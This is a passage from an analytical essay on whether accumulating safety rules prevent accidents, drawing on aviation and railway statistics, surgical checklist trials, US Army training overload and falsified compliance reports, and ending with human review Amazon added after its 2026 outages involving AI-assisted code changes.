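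Blame is harder to deal with. A company can have a group approve each removal and record the reasons, so that no single manager is solely responsible. It can also point out, as Provan does, that a prosecutor may use a rule nobody follows against the company. Neither precaution is much comfort to a manager who signed a rule's removal before an accident. An expiry date avoids this problem because the rule lapses without anyone signing its removal, but it may also lapse without anyone checking whether it still mattered.

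## Whether more rules still prevent accidents

Removing a rule is dangerous only if the rule was preventing accidents. Amalberti doubted that aviation's newest rules were preventing any, because regulators kept adding rules while the accident rate stayed the same. Defenders of detailed rules think those additions are a large part of why flying is so safe. Airlines keep unusually good accident records, so at least some of these claims can be checked.

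### Airline accidents since the supposed plateau

In 2005 Amalberti and colleagues put that rate at about one accident per million flights. Amalberti had already questioned whether transport could get safer than one catastrophe in ten million.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined whether progress had stalled in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024). They calculated a passenger's chance of dying in an accident or a deliberate attack on each commercial flight they board. The table below shows the worldwide results from MIT News' *Study*, with the last column calculated from them.

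| Period | One death per | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times, over a shorter gap |

The risk has fallen by about 7 per cent a year, which halves it every decade. The figures show no sign of the "irreducible risk level we can't get below" that Barnett said people might expect. The largest improvement came between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017, just after Amalberti and colleagues had described aviation as stuck.

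But they counted accidents per flight, whereas Barnett and Reig Torra counted deaths per boarding, which can fall simply because more people survive crashes. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, a fall in the rate of roughly 5 per cent a year. That is a little slower than Barnett and Reig Torra's figure, but it is not a plateau.

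The rate of all accidents, fatal or not, is almost flat, which could be taken as evidence of the plateau, but it understates some improvement. According to IATA's *Safety Report* (2026), there were 1.31 accidents per million flights over the past ten years and 1.27 over the past five. Most were far from catastrophes. The most common in 2025 included aircraft scraping their tails on the runway and landing gear problems. Damage costing more than a million dollars can make an event an accident, and IATA notes that it has not adjusted this threshold for inflation since 2005, so the count now includes milder accidents.

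A single year of accident figures can prove little. IATA counted one fatal accident in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025. ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation, counted ten in 2024 and four in 2025. The two bodies define accidents differently, and with numbers this small, whether 2025 was better or worse than 2024 depends on the definition. Both found that more people died in 2025. Two crashes that year, of an Air India flight and an American regional jet, accounted for over 77 per cent of the deaths on board in IATA's count.

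Averages over several years fluctuate less than annual figures. The aviation data firm Cirium reports that passenger deaths averaged about 680 a year in the 2000s, 304 a year in the 2010s and 137 a year in the five years to 2024.

Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record. In each of the two safer groups, which include the United States, the European Union and China, the risk in 2018–2022 was about one death per 80 million boardings. That is well below one in ten million, which suggests that the countries with the longest rulebooks did not stop improving at that level while others caught up. The figure depends on very few accidents, though, and a single crash in China caused 123 of the 153 deaths. Per flight, the worldwide risk is still above one in ten million.

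### What else changed while the rules multiplied

An industry that was already very safe has therefore become much safer. Amalberti was wrong about that, or at least too early, but he could still be right about the rules. Australia's aviation regulations grew by roughly 6 per cent a year in the two decades after 2001, while the worldwide risk of flying fell by about 7 per cent a year. We can learn very little from these two trends about whether the added rules made flying safer.

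Barnett and Reig Torra measured the risk but did not try to explain why it fell. Barnett suggests that technology (such as collision warnings for pilots), extensive training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators all contributed. Researchers trying to explain the improvement in American nuclear power after Three Mile Island also have difficulty separating the causes.

Amalberti could accept all of Barnett's figures and give the credit to engineers. A defender of regulation would reply that regulators often make airlines buy what the engineers invent. Both could be right, because there are two kinds of rule. Requiring an airline to fit a warning system costs it money for installation and maintenance but takes little of a pilot's time on each flight, while requiring another check before take-off takes time on every flight for as long as the rule is in force. Only the second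 kind does much to make a pilot's rulebook impossible to follow, and a worldwide accident rate cannot show how much each kind contributed to safety.

The trend also concerns the whole rulebook, whereas a regulator decides whether to add more rules. The two-hundredth new document of the year might prevent no accidents, even though flying might become far more dangerous if airlines threw out all their procedures.

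### How long it takes to see the effect of one rule

The obvious way to test a single rule is to compare accidents before and after it. With five million flights a year and one catastrophic accident per million, a regulator needs about 150 years of records on each side to detect a 10 per cent drop in the accident rate. The world's airlines together made 38.7 million flights in 2025, so pooling their records should reveal it sooner.

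The same test works for a rule of any strength. If $\mu$ is the number of catastrophes to expect in the period before the rule, and $r$ is the share of them that the rule prevents, the expected difference reaches two standard deviations when

$$r\mu \geq 2\sqrt{(2-r)\mu} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu \geq \frac{4(2-r)}{r^2}$$

A rule that prevents a tenth of catastrophes has $r = 0.1$, so $\mu$ must be at least 760. At one catastrophe per million exposures, that requires 760 million exposures before the rule and another 760 million after it. The table converts this into years of worldwide flying.

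| Share of catastrophes prevented | Catastrophes needed before the rule | Years on each side, at 1 per million flights | Years on each side, at 1 per 5.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,120 | 81 | 451 |
| 10% | 760 | 20 | 110 |
| 25% | 112 | 3 | 16 |
| 50% | 24 | Under 1 | 3.5 |

These times are minimums. Even after that many years, a rule that prevented a tenth of catastrophes would pass the test only about half the time, because chance can hide a real effect. The airlines would need roughly twice as long to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

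Other influences on risk would also keep changing. If risk falls by 7 per cent a year anyway, a 10 per cent drop is about 17 months of ordinary progress. A regulator who compared the decade before a rule with the decade after it would therefore see a large improvement whether or not the rule worked.

Small effects do add up. Ten rules that each prevented 5 per cent of catastrophes would together prevent about 40 per cent. At today's accident rate, detecting that drop would take around six years of data from before the rules and another six from after. The regulator could then say that accidents had fallen since the rules came in, but not which of the ten had helped. This is why we can easily see the long improvement in the airline figures but not how much any one rule contributed to it.

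A rule can be worth having even if nobody could prove from the accident count that it works. For example, the world now has about seven fatal airline accidents a year by IATA's rate, so a rule that prevented a tenth of them would prevent about seven a decade.

### Fifty years of Norwegian trains

Amalberti's 2001 paper led Elvik and Voll, two researchers at Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, to ask what happens to an industry that has almost no accidents left to learn from. For *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* (2014), they used official statistics, train operators' annual reports and old newspapers to compile the accident record of Norway's mainline railways from 1962 to 2011. They found 23 fatal accidents in which trains collided, derailed or hit a fixed object. These killed 81 people, 46 of them in two crashes, in 1975 and 2000.

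Whether a given decade looks safe therefore depends largely on whether it contains one of those two crashes. Elvik and Voll dealt with this by fitting a smooth curve to the whole period:

$$\lambda(t) = \alpha\, k_t\, e^{\beta t}$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is the predicted number of accidents in period $t$, $k_t$ is the distance trains covered, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\beta$ is the rate at which risk changes. For most kinds of accident the risk fell by 3 to 5 per cent a year. Total accidents per kilometre, including those at level crossings, fell by more than 80 per cent over the 50 years. The exception was collisions with fixed objects, which seemed to become more common, possibly because wetter weather was causing landslides.

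By 2011 the curve predicted one fatal train accident about every six years. The overall accident rate had been unusually low from 2006 to 2009 and then rose for two years. The rate might have been levelling off, or a run of good luck might have ended. Even with half a century of data, Elvik and Voll could not tell which. They also did not count rules, so their study cannot show whether new rules helped.

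Railways, like airlines, can use reports of smaller incidents in place of accidents to measure safety. In Norway these reports rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. Elvik and Voll give three possible explanations: hazards were getting out of control, staff were getting better at catching them, or people had become more willing to report. Accidents per report fell steeply until 2007, which fits the second explanation, but then stopped falling. There were about 500 reports for every accident, and an inspector who read them all still might not know whether the railway was getting safer.

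The Norwegian study also suggests how a new precaution can achieve less than its designers expect. Trains passed a red signal nearly 700 times a year, often because the signal was faulty or had changed too late. None of these events had led to a collision since 2000, partly because automatic brakes stop a train that passes a red signal. Some drivers had come to rely on the brakes, and one told researchers that he now and then let them stop the train. The brakes still make the railway safer, but by less than they would if drivers had stayed as careful as before.

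A rule can even help cause an accident. Norwegian staff are supposed to apply the parking brake when a train will stand for more than four hours. Nobody at the Alnabru yard in Oslo knew this rule in 2010, when an operator released the track brakes by mistake and a set of empty wagons ran away down to the harbour. The parking brake would have held them. But in 1993 a driver set off with the parking brake still on, noticed smoke after about ten kilometres, and got out to release it. The locomotive rolled backwards without its driver and hit a local train, killing several people. Requiring the brake more often would prevent some runaways like the one at Alnabru, but it would also create more chances for accidents like the one in 1993.

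### What a rule costs for each death

If accident counts cannot show the benefit of a rule, an analyst can start with its cost, which is easier to find. *Review of Regulatory Emphasis on Transportation Safety in the United States, 2002–2009* (Waycaster, Matsumura and colleagues, 2018) does this for American transport. Haftka and Kim, who found that the safest modes attract the most regulatory spending, helped write it. The paper divides the government's own estimates of what new safety regulations cost by the number of people who died.

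| Mode | Deaths per billion passenger-miles | Cost of new regulation per death |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 0.038 | $31 million |
| Buses | 0.26 | $69 million |
| Commuter aircraft and air taxis | 4–11 | $11 million |
| Private road vehicles | 9.09 | $0.15 million |
| Private aircraft | 30–160 | $0.50 million |

The US Department of Transportation considers a measure worthwhile if it costs no more than $9.1 million per death prevented. Airline regulation cost more than three times that amount per death prevented, and about 200 times as much as regulation of private road vehicles. By that standard, most of the airline money may seem to have been wasted.

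But these are the deaths that happened, not the ones that regulation prevented. In an invented example, new rules cost 600 million dollars a year and 20 people still die, so the ratio is 30 million dollars per death. It would be the same if the rules had saved 200 other people, at 3 million each, or if they had saved nobody. A rulebook that prevented every death would have the worst ratio, because there would be no deaths to divide by. Waycaster and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate the deaths prevented. They also counted a regulation that affected several modes once for each mode, which inflates some totals.

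Their figures are better evidence of where regulators direct their attention than of whether regulation works. To assess whether it works, they took two airline crashes and calculated how likely a repeat of each accident would have to be for the response to pay for itself.

In November 2001 an Airbus A300 lost its tail fin over New York after the co-pilot pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side, and the crash killed 265 people. The regulator later required airlines to fit a device that limits how far the pedals can move. The whole response, including the investigation, cost about 52 million dollars. That spending would break even if the chance of a repeat was about 6 in a billion per flight. Fatal accidents from all causes happened about 180 times per billion departures, so the response was worthwhile if this fault made up at least a thirtieth of the total risk.

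The second crash, of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2000, killed all 88 people on board. The thread of a large screw that moves part of the tail wore down and gave way because mechanics had not greased it enough and the inspections were too far apart. The regulator ordered repeated inspections and greasing on that type of jet and on several Boeing models. Waycaster and colleagues estimated that this would cost about 18.5 million dollars, mostly for labour. The order would be worth its cost if the fault accounted for only one part in 1,500 of the risk of a fatal accident.

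Both responses look like good value, and the second is a classic post-incident rule. Waycaster and colleagues also examined two large car recalls and found one probably slightly worthwhile and the other probably not. Correcting a fault in an airliner costs less per person protected, because there are few aircraft and each carries many people. Even in a very safe industry, a rule can evidently be worth its cost if it deals with a specific fault that could kill a planeload of people.

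There are good reasons not to extend this result to aviation rules in general. Waycaster and colleagues chose the most prominent accidents, used rough figures and assumed that each remedy would work completely. The two responses made up only about 1 per cent of the cost of the aviation regulations the team reviewed. The team also measured cost in dollars, which assumes that an airline can buy the extra hours. The greasing may be worth its cost, but the mechanic, like the fitter at the bus depot, may not have time to do it during a shift.

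### One surgical checklist, two results

Safety rules are easier to test in surgery than in aviation, because deaths are common enough in surgery for studies to measure a change. Even so, two studies of the same procedure reached different results.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial of a 19-item checklist in eight volunteer hospitals, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team confirms aloud who the patient is, what operation they need and whether they have allergies. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the count of sponges and instruments. The researchers helped a team at each hospital to introduce the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5 per cent of 3,733 patients before it was introduced to 0.8 per cent of 3,955 patients afterwards, and complications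 fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after the checklist's introduction at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. After adjusting for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but chance could explain both changes.

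Lucian Leape, an American surgeon and patient-safety researcher, thought the most likely explanation was that many Ontario teams had not really used the checklist. The hospitals reported that nearly all of them had, but staff can tick a form without stopping to talk. On this view, the checklist works when a hospital makes the effort to train people and adapt it, and a government order can't produce that effort.

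The first study may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, and staff who know researchers are watching may take more care over everything. Among the four hospitals in richer countries, the fall in deaths was small enough to be due to chance. Ontario's hospitals resembled those four more than the others, and their patients were less likely to die to begin with.

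The calculation for airlines suggests a third reading of the Ontario study. At a death rate of 0.71 per cent, the province had roughly 780 deaths in the months before the checklist, and about 760 are needed for an even chance of detecting a 10 per cent improvement. The study found a fall of 8.5 per cent, which, if real, means about 60 more patients survived in the three months after the checklist was introduced. The study is therefore good evidence that the order did not halve deaths across the province, but only weak evidence that it had no effect.

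The most plausible answer combines all three explanations: the checklist has a modest benefit, the first study overstated it, and some Ontario hospitals missed it by treating the checklist as a form. These results don't test Amalberti's claim, which concerns activities much safer than surgery. But they do mean that a rule's success in a trial is a poor guide to its effect once everyone has to follow it.

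### Taking rules away

Trials can also test the effect of removing rules, though few have done so. In the best-known one, Dekker worked with Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, to compare stores that kept its safety procedures with stores that dropped many of them. By Dekker's account, injuries did not rise in the stores that dropped procedures.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove unnecessary safety rules from supermarkets, where most injuries are cuts, falls and strained backs, which are common enough to measure in a trial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten stores with 150 staff each drop their rules, and that 5 per cent of workers normally get hurt each year. The stores would expect 75 injuries a year, and the same kind of test as for the airlines, adapted to look for an increase, could detect a 25 per cent rise in just under two years.

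The same trial would be almost useless for testing a rule against a rare disaster. If dropping the rules caused one extra death a year for every 100,000 workers, the first extra death at those ten stores would take 67 years on average. An airline that wanted to drop a rule would have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. It would have to rely on the kind of estimate that Waycaster and colleagues made for the Alaska Airlines screw, which requires knowing which failure the rule is meant to prevent.

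## What people do when they cannot follow every rule

Comparing stores that keep their safety rules with stores that drop them is useful only if staff in the first group follow the rules. Hospitals in Ontario reported using the surgical checklist for nearly every operation, but some teams may have only ticked the form. Amalberti and the clutter researchers expect such gaps between reports and practice wherever rules have piled up, because people who can't follow every rule must leave some out. A believer in strict compliance could fairly ask for evidence that following every rule was impossible and that staff respond by quietly choosing which to follow. Some of the best evidence on both points comes from the United States Army.

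### 297 days of training in 256 days

*Stifled Innovation* (Wong, 2002) reports that the U.S. Army's chief of staff asked a group of officers at the Army War College to add up the training that company commanders had to provide. A company is a unit of roughly 100 to 200 soldiers, usually led by a captain. The group found more than 100 separate requirements in the directives of every headquarters from the Department of the Army down to the brigade. Using estimates from former commanders and an Army research centre, it calculated that the training would take 297 ten-hour days a year. After weekends, public holidays and other days off, only 256 days were available.

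The chief of staff had hoped to halve the training that was not directly related to combat, such as equal-opportunity classes. But this took up only 43 of the 297 days of training, so halving it would have left about 276, still 20 more than were available. Abolishing it would have left 254 days, which would have fitted into the 256 available but not into the 242 that the Army's own guidance set as a baseline. Most of the company commanders interviewed were reluctant to abolish these classes. As at the bus depot, each requirement seemed worthwhile, but there were too many to meet them all.

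The total is an estimate, and it may be too high if one field exercise could satisfy several requirements. Wong doesn't say which requirements followed an accident, so the total includes overload from every cause, not just from post-incident rules. But it leaves out most of the paperwork. Commanders named more than 125 kinds of information they had to record, including which soldiers had Firestone tyres on their vehicles.

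Ten years later, in 2012, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations where companies were going through the cycle of preparation for deployment. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) reports that the companies could not complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks at any of them. This is stronger evidence than the sum of required days, because it doesn't depend on estimates of how long a class takes.

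### How overload turns into false reports

Wong and Stephen Gerras, both retired officers at the War College, wanted to know what companies reported instead of saying that they couldn't finish their training. They talked with scores of officers, from captains at two Army bases to former brigade commanders and staff at the Pentagon. Many insisted at first that they had never sent a false report, but their accounts usually started to change after about 20 minutes.

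One captain described how a squad of nine would pick its smartest member to take an online course nine times, so that everyone had a certificate. Another unit, deployed overseas, did its quarterly training on preventing sexual assault by calling the platoons to the radio and telling them not to touch girls. Officers also sign forms every year to confirm regular counselling sessions that seldom take place, and they invent dates that avoid weekends.

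Wong and Gerras attribute much of this to the Army's refusal to accept any other answer. Suppose that ten companies have each completed 85 per cent of their training, and nine commanders report 100 per cent. The tenth commander, who reports 85, looks like the worst, although all ten companies did the same amount. One officer described almost exactly this fear. The Army was shrinking at the time, so an unfavourable comparison could end a career. Every false report also makes the next honest one riskier, because it raises the standard that an honest commander appears to have missed.

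The people who receive these reports often know they are wrong. Several Pentagon staff officers said nobody believed the compliance data, and one admitted submitting inaccurate figures in an earlier job. A colonel explained that the brigade's weekly report was due on Friday, so the battalions wrote theirs on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday. The companies had to describe events that had not happened yet.

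Wong and Gerras want senior officers to admit that they have faced the same pressure, and they want a central authority to compare all the requirements with the time available. For minor matters, they recommend checking a sample of units instead of asking every officer for a signature. They also ask leaders to aim for full compliance but accept reports of 85 per cent compliance in some areas. Cutting requirements would not be enough, because if the Army still refused to accept reports of unfinished work, commanders would go on inventing results for whatever they had no time to do.

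The discussions can't show how common false reporting is, because Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample or count how many officers admitted to it, and they chose which remarks to quote. Some of the deception they describe has nothing to do with too many rules. For example, units arriving in a war zone listed equipment as missing so that the Army would send more. A War College study in 1970 had already found inaccurate reporting throughout the Army, and quoted a captain who blamed impossible demands from above. The discussions are good evidence of how an overloaded unit comes to send a false report, but the inspector general's visits are better evidence that units were overloaded.

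### A working day of 26.7 hours

Family doctors have a similar problem with medical guidelines. The estimate of 21.7 hours a day dates from 2009. *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care* (Porter, Boyd and colleagues, 2022) made a new estimate by applying the 2020 American guidelines to 1,000 simulated patient lists of 2,500 adults each, drawn from a national health survey. It also estimated how much of the work a doctor could pass to nurses, dieticians and counsellors.

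| Work | Doctor alone, hours a day | Doctor with a team, hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| Ten common chronic diseases | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Acute illness | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Records and messages | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| **Total** | **26.7** | **9.3** |

Counselling takes up more than ten of the 14.1 hours for prevention. Weight-loss advice alone takes 4.1 hours, because in trials it worked only with a dozen or more sessions a year. The figures for chronic disease are less certain, since Porter and colleagues had little data on the length of visits and assumed ten minutes for each disease. Their total ranges from 4.5 to 32 hours, depending on the assumptions.

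Whether a doctor can follow the guidelines depends heavily on staffing. With a team and a list of 2,000 patients, the doctor's share of the work falls to about 7.4 hours, which fits into an ordinary working day. But *Prioritizing Patients With the Greatest Care Needs* (Niklasson, Montori and Johansson, 2025) points out that other health workers are in short supply too. It cites an estimate that following the British lifestyle recommendations alone would take five times as many nurses as the country has.

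Hospital staff also have to follow local policies. Carthey and colleagues (2011), in *Breaking the rules*, counted 75 guidelines and policies that applied to one patient who came into a British hospital for emergency surgery on a broken hip. A nurse on the ward is unlikely to have read them all, let alone remember them. The count doesn't measure how long the policies take to follow, though, and some may take only seconds.

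Johansson, Guyatt and Montori (2023), in *Guidelines should consider clinicians’ time needed to treat*, propose that the committees that write guidelines estimate how much time each recommendation will take. The "time needed to treat" is a share of the time that clinicians have:

$$\text{TNT}_i = \frac{t_i\, n_i}{T}$$

Here $t_i$ is the time that recommendation $i$ takes for one patient, $n_i$ is the number of eligible patients, and $T$ is the clinicians' total time. Suppose a doctor has 1,500 hours a year for patients, and a new guideline recommends ten minutes of advice for 600 of them. (These numbers are invented.) The advice would take 100 hours, or 6.7 per cent of the doctor's patient time. A committee might well accept that, but 15 such recommendations would take up all 1,500 hours. Because each result is a share of the same total, committees can add them up and see when they pass 100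 per cent. Beyond that, the doctor cannot follow every recommendation, like the fitter whose rules took longer than the shift. But a committee on skin cancer has little reason to count the hours that a committee on diabetes has already used.

### What predicts rule-bending

People break rules for several reasons, and being unable to follow them all is only one. Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues tested their four reasons, such as expecting to have to bend the rules, on 182 operators and supervisors on North Sea oil and gas platforms. Together, the four reasons accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in rule-breaking. A rival model, in which people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, accounted for 20 per cent.

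Supervision may still be useful. Hudson and colleagues think it predicted little because the companies they studied already supervised their staff well, so more supervision would add little. A company with hardly any supervision might get a different result. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Someone who breaks rules every week will expect to break them next week, whether or not the work requires it.

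Hudson and colleagues also describe an earlier survey that asked offshore workers whether they had broken rules and whether they minded doing so. Only 22.5 per cent had not recently broken rules and disliked the idea of doing so. Another 33.8 per cent hadn't broken rules but would have little trouble doing so if they needed to. A clean record may therefore mean only that a worker has not yet needed to break a rule.

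Iszatt-White saw how a difficult job could lead British road crews to keep false records of their tool use. Using drills and saws for too long can cause vibration white finger, a painful and disabling condition, so the law limits workers' daily exposure. Crews estimated their hours at the end of the day instead of timing them, which let them finish jobs they would otherwise have had to leave. Managers ignored this because enforcing the limit would have meant rescheduling the work or changing the rosters.

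One foreman developed white finger after bringing a tree-clearing contract back on schedule. The foreman told Iszatt-White that managers praised the progress without asking how one chainsaw operator could clear so much, when the work would have needed "a coach load". The foreman described an unspoken pressure to meet the targets and thought the managers "kind of guilty", but was not bitter towards the company, having known the limit on chainsaw use all along. More operators could have done the job within the limit, and the foreman later pushed the company to train them.

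### How violations become normal

Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues (2006), in *Violations and migrations in health care*, explain how an organisation comes to accept departures like these. A new system starts with rules that keep people well away from danger. Pressure to produce more and people's wish to make their own jobs easier then push the work beyond those limits. Managers tolerate the change because the work gets done faster and nothing bad happens. After a while the violation becomes the usual way of working, and neither staff nor managers notice it any more.

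The risk is that some people then go much further. If nearly everyone drives at 120 kilometres an hour on a motorway with a limit of 110, and the police ignore it, a driver who does 150 is harder to challenge because anyone who objects is speeding too. One of the captains who spoke to Wong and Gerras had a similar worry about the Army. Officers couldn't discuss what they misreported, so each decided privately what was acceptable, and the captain feared that some would go too far.

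People can drift away from even those rules they have plenty of time to follow, as the road crews did when they pretended to fasten their seat belts on the way past the depot's security point. But overload makes drift more likely, because managers who know that the work depends on a violation have a strong reason to overlook it. Rules that permit less and less, as Reason describes, lead to the same result, because workers eventually have to break one to do the job.

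Regulators can run out of time as well. *How policy growth affects policy implementation* (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2024) examines public agencies that have to carry out more and more laws without a matching increase in staff. The agencies respond with "policy triage", putting their effort into some laws and delaying or neglecting others. An inspector may then visit some sites less often or not at all, even though the law still applies there.

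Some agencies neglect much less of their work than others, even when their duties have grown a lot. Knill and colleagues attribute this partly to politics. An agency is in a better position if ministers can't easily blame it for poor enforcement, and if it has ways to press for more money and staff. Committed employees can also absorb extra work for a time. An overloaded organisation can sometimes get the resources it needs, but only if it tells someone it lacks them.

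### Ranking by risk, or by what gets checked

When people must leave something out, how they choose matters a great deal. The fitter at the bus depot has to save 14 minutes a shift, and could do so by cutting the handover record from 30 minutes to 16, without skipping any work on brakes, wheels or batteries, or by skipping seven of the ten battery inspections. A fitter who ranks tasks by danger might shorten the record. But supervisors read the record every morning and nobody watches the battery inspections, so a fitter who is mainly worried about the next audit would write the full record and sign for battery inspections that were never done.

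Some people clearly rank requirements by importance. Army officers told Wong and Gerras that requests to evacuate casualties were prompt and accurate, because everyone understood what they were for. Company commanders who were short of time usually cut the classes that mattered least for combat. *Guidelines and clinicians' time needed to treat*, a letter to the *BMJ* from a London family doctor (Marlowe, 2023), defends general practitioners as skilled at rapid triage and objects to managers using guidelines to judge performance. Johansson is less confident. In a summary published by EGPRN, a European network for research in general practice, she predicts that unguided choices under time pressure will be "implicit, variable, and likely often misguided".

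Zhang, Rothberg and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Physician Priorities in Delivery of Preventive Care*, provide a partial test. They asked 137 doctors at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, what they would discuss with two invented patients, both of whom smoked, were overweight and had high blood pressure. In a 40-minute visit, the doctors said they would cover nearly everything on the list. With five minutes left at the end of a short visit, the typical doctor chose four or five topics. Most ranked quitting smoking and controlling blood pressure among their top three for both patients.

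The researchers compared these choices with a mathematical model of how many years of life each measure would add. For each patient, most doctors agreed on only one of the three measures that would add the most years. They tended to pass over weight loss, and over diet and exercise. For the first patient, a 50-year-old woman, both added more years in the model than stopping smoking.

The doctors' choices may be better than they look. The model ranks measures by years of life gained, but a doctor with five minutes needs to know the gain per minute. Porter and colleagues say that advice on weight takes a dozen sessions to work, so leaving it out of a five-minute conversation may be sensible. The doctors were also answering a survey, and might choose differently with a real patient.

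The survey also gives some support to the worry about audits. Nearly all the doctors said helping patients live longer was important to their choice, but 82 per cent also gave weight to the reminders in the electronic record. A reminder may direct a doctor to something useful, or to something merely easy to record. Niklasson and colleagues give the example of a 74-year-old woman who can't sleep after her son's suicide. To meet performance measures, her doctor would spend the visit on cholesterol and an alcohol questionnaire.

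Even experienced people disagree about which rules are trivial. Some of the officers thought it acceptable not to report a soldier's accidental shot if it did no harm. Others, especially in combat units, considered such a shot a serious breach that a leader must report. Officers also took more care with information that a senior commander would read than with figures for a staff office. They may have been protecting their reputations, or saving their time for reports that would affect a decision.

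One captain's choice shows why it is risky to leave such rankings to a single person under pressure. A roadside bomb injured a platoon leader and the officer who was about to take over. The captain falsified the recorded distance between one of them and the blast so that nobody would order an evacuation for a possible brain injury. The captain believed soldiers would die if the platoon lost its leaders. This ranking by risk may have been right, but the false distance also kept the medical staff from judging the danger to that officer.

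### What silence costs

A headquarters that always receives reports of 100 per cent compliance can't tell a company with time to spare from one that is 41 days short. If it adds another two days of training, the next report will still be 100 per cent. The false reports protect each commander, but they also remove the best argument against the next requirement. The people who write the rules may be willing to change them, but they have no evidence that anything is wrong.

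After an accident, the same records can mislead investigators. If the forms show that everyone followed the rules, the investigators may recommend another rule. If they discover that one person skipped a check, they may blame that person without learning that the whole shift skips it. They don't find out how long the work takes in either case.

Coworkers rely on false records too. Hudson and colleagues observe that people who break a rule nearly always assume that everyone else is following theirs. Suppose two people inspect the same part, and each misses one fault in ten. If they work independently, only one fault in a hundred gets past both. If the second inspector signs without looking, one in ten gets through, and the first inspector still believes there is a second check. If the second inspection were openly dropped, the first inspector would at least know to take more care.

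An inaccurate record may also go unnoticed until someone needs the equipment. One of Wong and Gerras's captains had reported for months that 90 per cent of the unit's vehicles were ready, while expecting them to break down if anyone ordered a move. In March 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that a brigade's worth of Bradley armoured vehicles in Europe were unusable, although units had initially reported them as fit to fight. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the Army was short of mechanics and using the vehicles heavily. The initial reports were far from the truth, though that doesn't show that anyone lied.

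Some workplaces make it easier to speak up. Iszatt-White found that workers on the road contracts with the lowest accident rates reported faulty equipment and unsuitable procedures at regular safety meetings, where managers often agreed to changes. At one meeting, a worker explained that anti-vibration gloves got stuck in the grip of a tool, and the contract manager immediately ordered a trial of other combinations. These contracts may have been safer for other reasons, such as better managers, but the managers there learned about a problem they would not have seen from a signed form.

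Hudson and colleagues suggest that managers elsewhere ask workers whether they expect to have to break any rules and, if so, why nobody has done anything about it. Asking workers whether they intend to follow the rules is of little use, because they will say yes. They will answer honestly only if they trust the manager not to punish them.

The Army has since shortened its list of mandatory training more than once, though a shorter list doesn't always mean less work. In 2018, the Army stopped requiring separate training on roadside bombs and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but told units to include both in their other training, according to the U.S. Army's *Army secretary releases reduction requirement memos to improve readiness*. A larger revision in 2025 cut the list from 27 items to 16, according to Military Times' *Army slashes mandatory training requirements with regulation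 update* (2025), or from 24 to 17, according to the U.S. Army's *Army streamlines training requirements to enhance warfighting readiness* (2025).

Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that the 2025 revision also lets commanders decide whether their soldiers need training in six categories. Commanders had long made such choices without permission, and for these categories they no longer have to hide it. For the training that is still mandatory, honest reporting depends largely on whether a commander can now report 85 per cent completion without being the only one to do so.

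## Human review added to AI systems after failures

It is hard to tell which items on the Army's training list were added because of an accident. Rules requiring people to check the work of AI systems are newer, so it is easier to see what event each one followed, which older rules it was added to, and whether anyone set aside time for it. Amazon has added such checks for its engineers and American judges have added them for lawyers, both after something went wrong. The European Union wrote its version into law in advance.

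### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail website failed repeatedly in the first week of March 2026. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at the checkout, and the company reportedly lost about 120,000 orders. It lost another 6.3 million orders in an outage on 5 March, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The outage lasted six hours, and shoppers could not pay, see prices or open their accounts. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report that the site had four serious incidents in one week.

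Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the technology behind the shop, used the weekly operations meeting on 10 March to go through the outages. He reportedly planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any change made with the help of AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). A document prepared for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. That reference was deleted before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

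Amazon denied most of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon blamed its own systems for letting one person's mistake spread so widely. It also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI were false. *Governing AI Agents*, an essay from the American business school Wharton, nevertheless presents the senior sign-off as a fact.

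Amazon did tighten its reviews, though. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers if they fail. Engineers had to record each change in an internal documentation and approval tool, get two people to review it, and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell wrote that these "temporary safety practices" would introduce "controlled friction".

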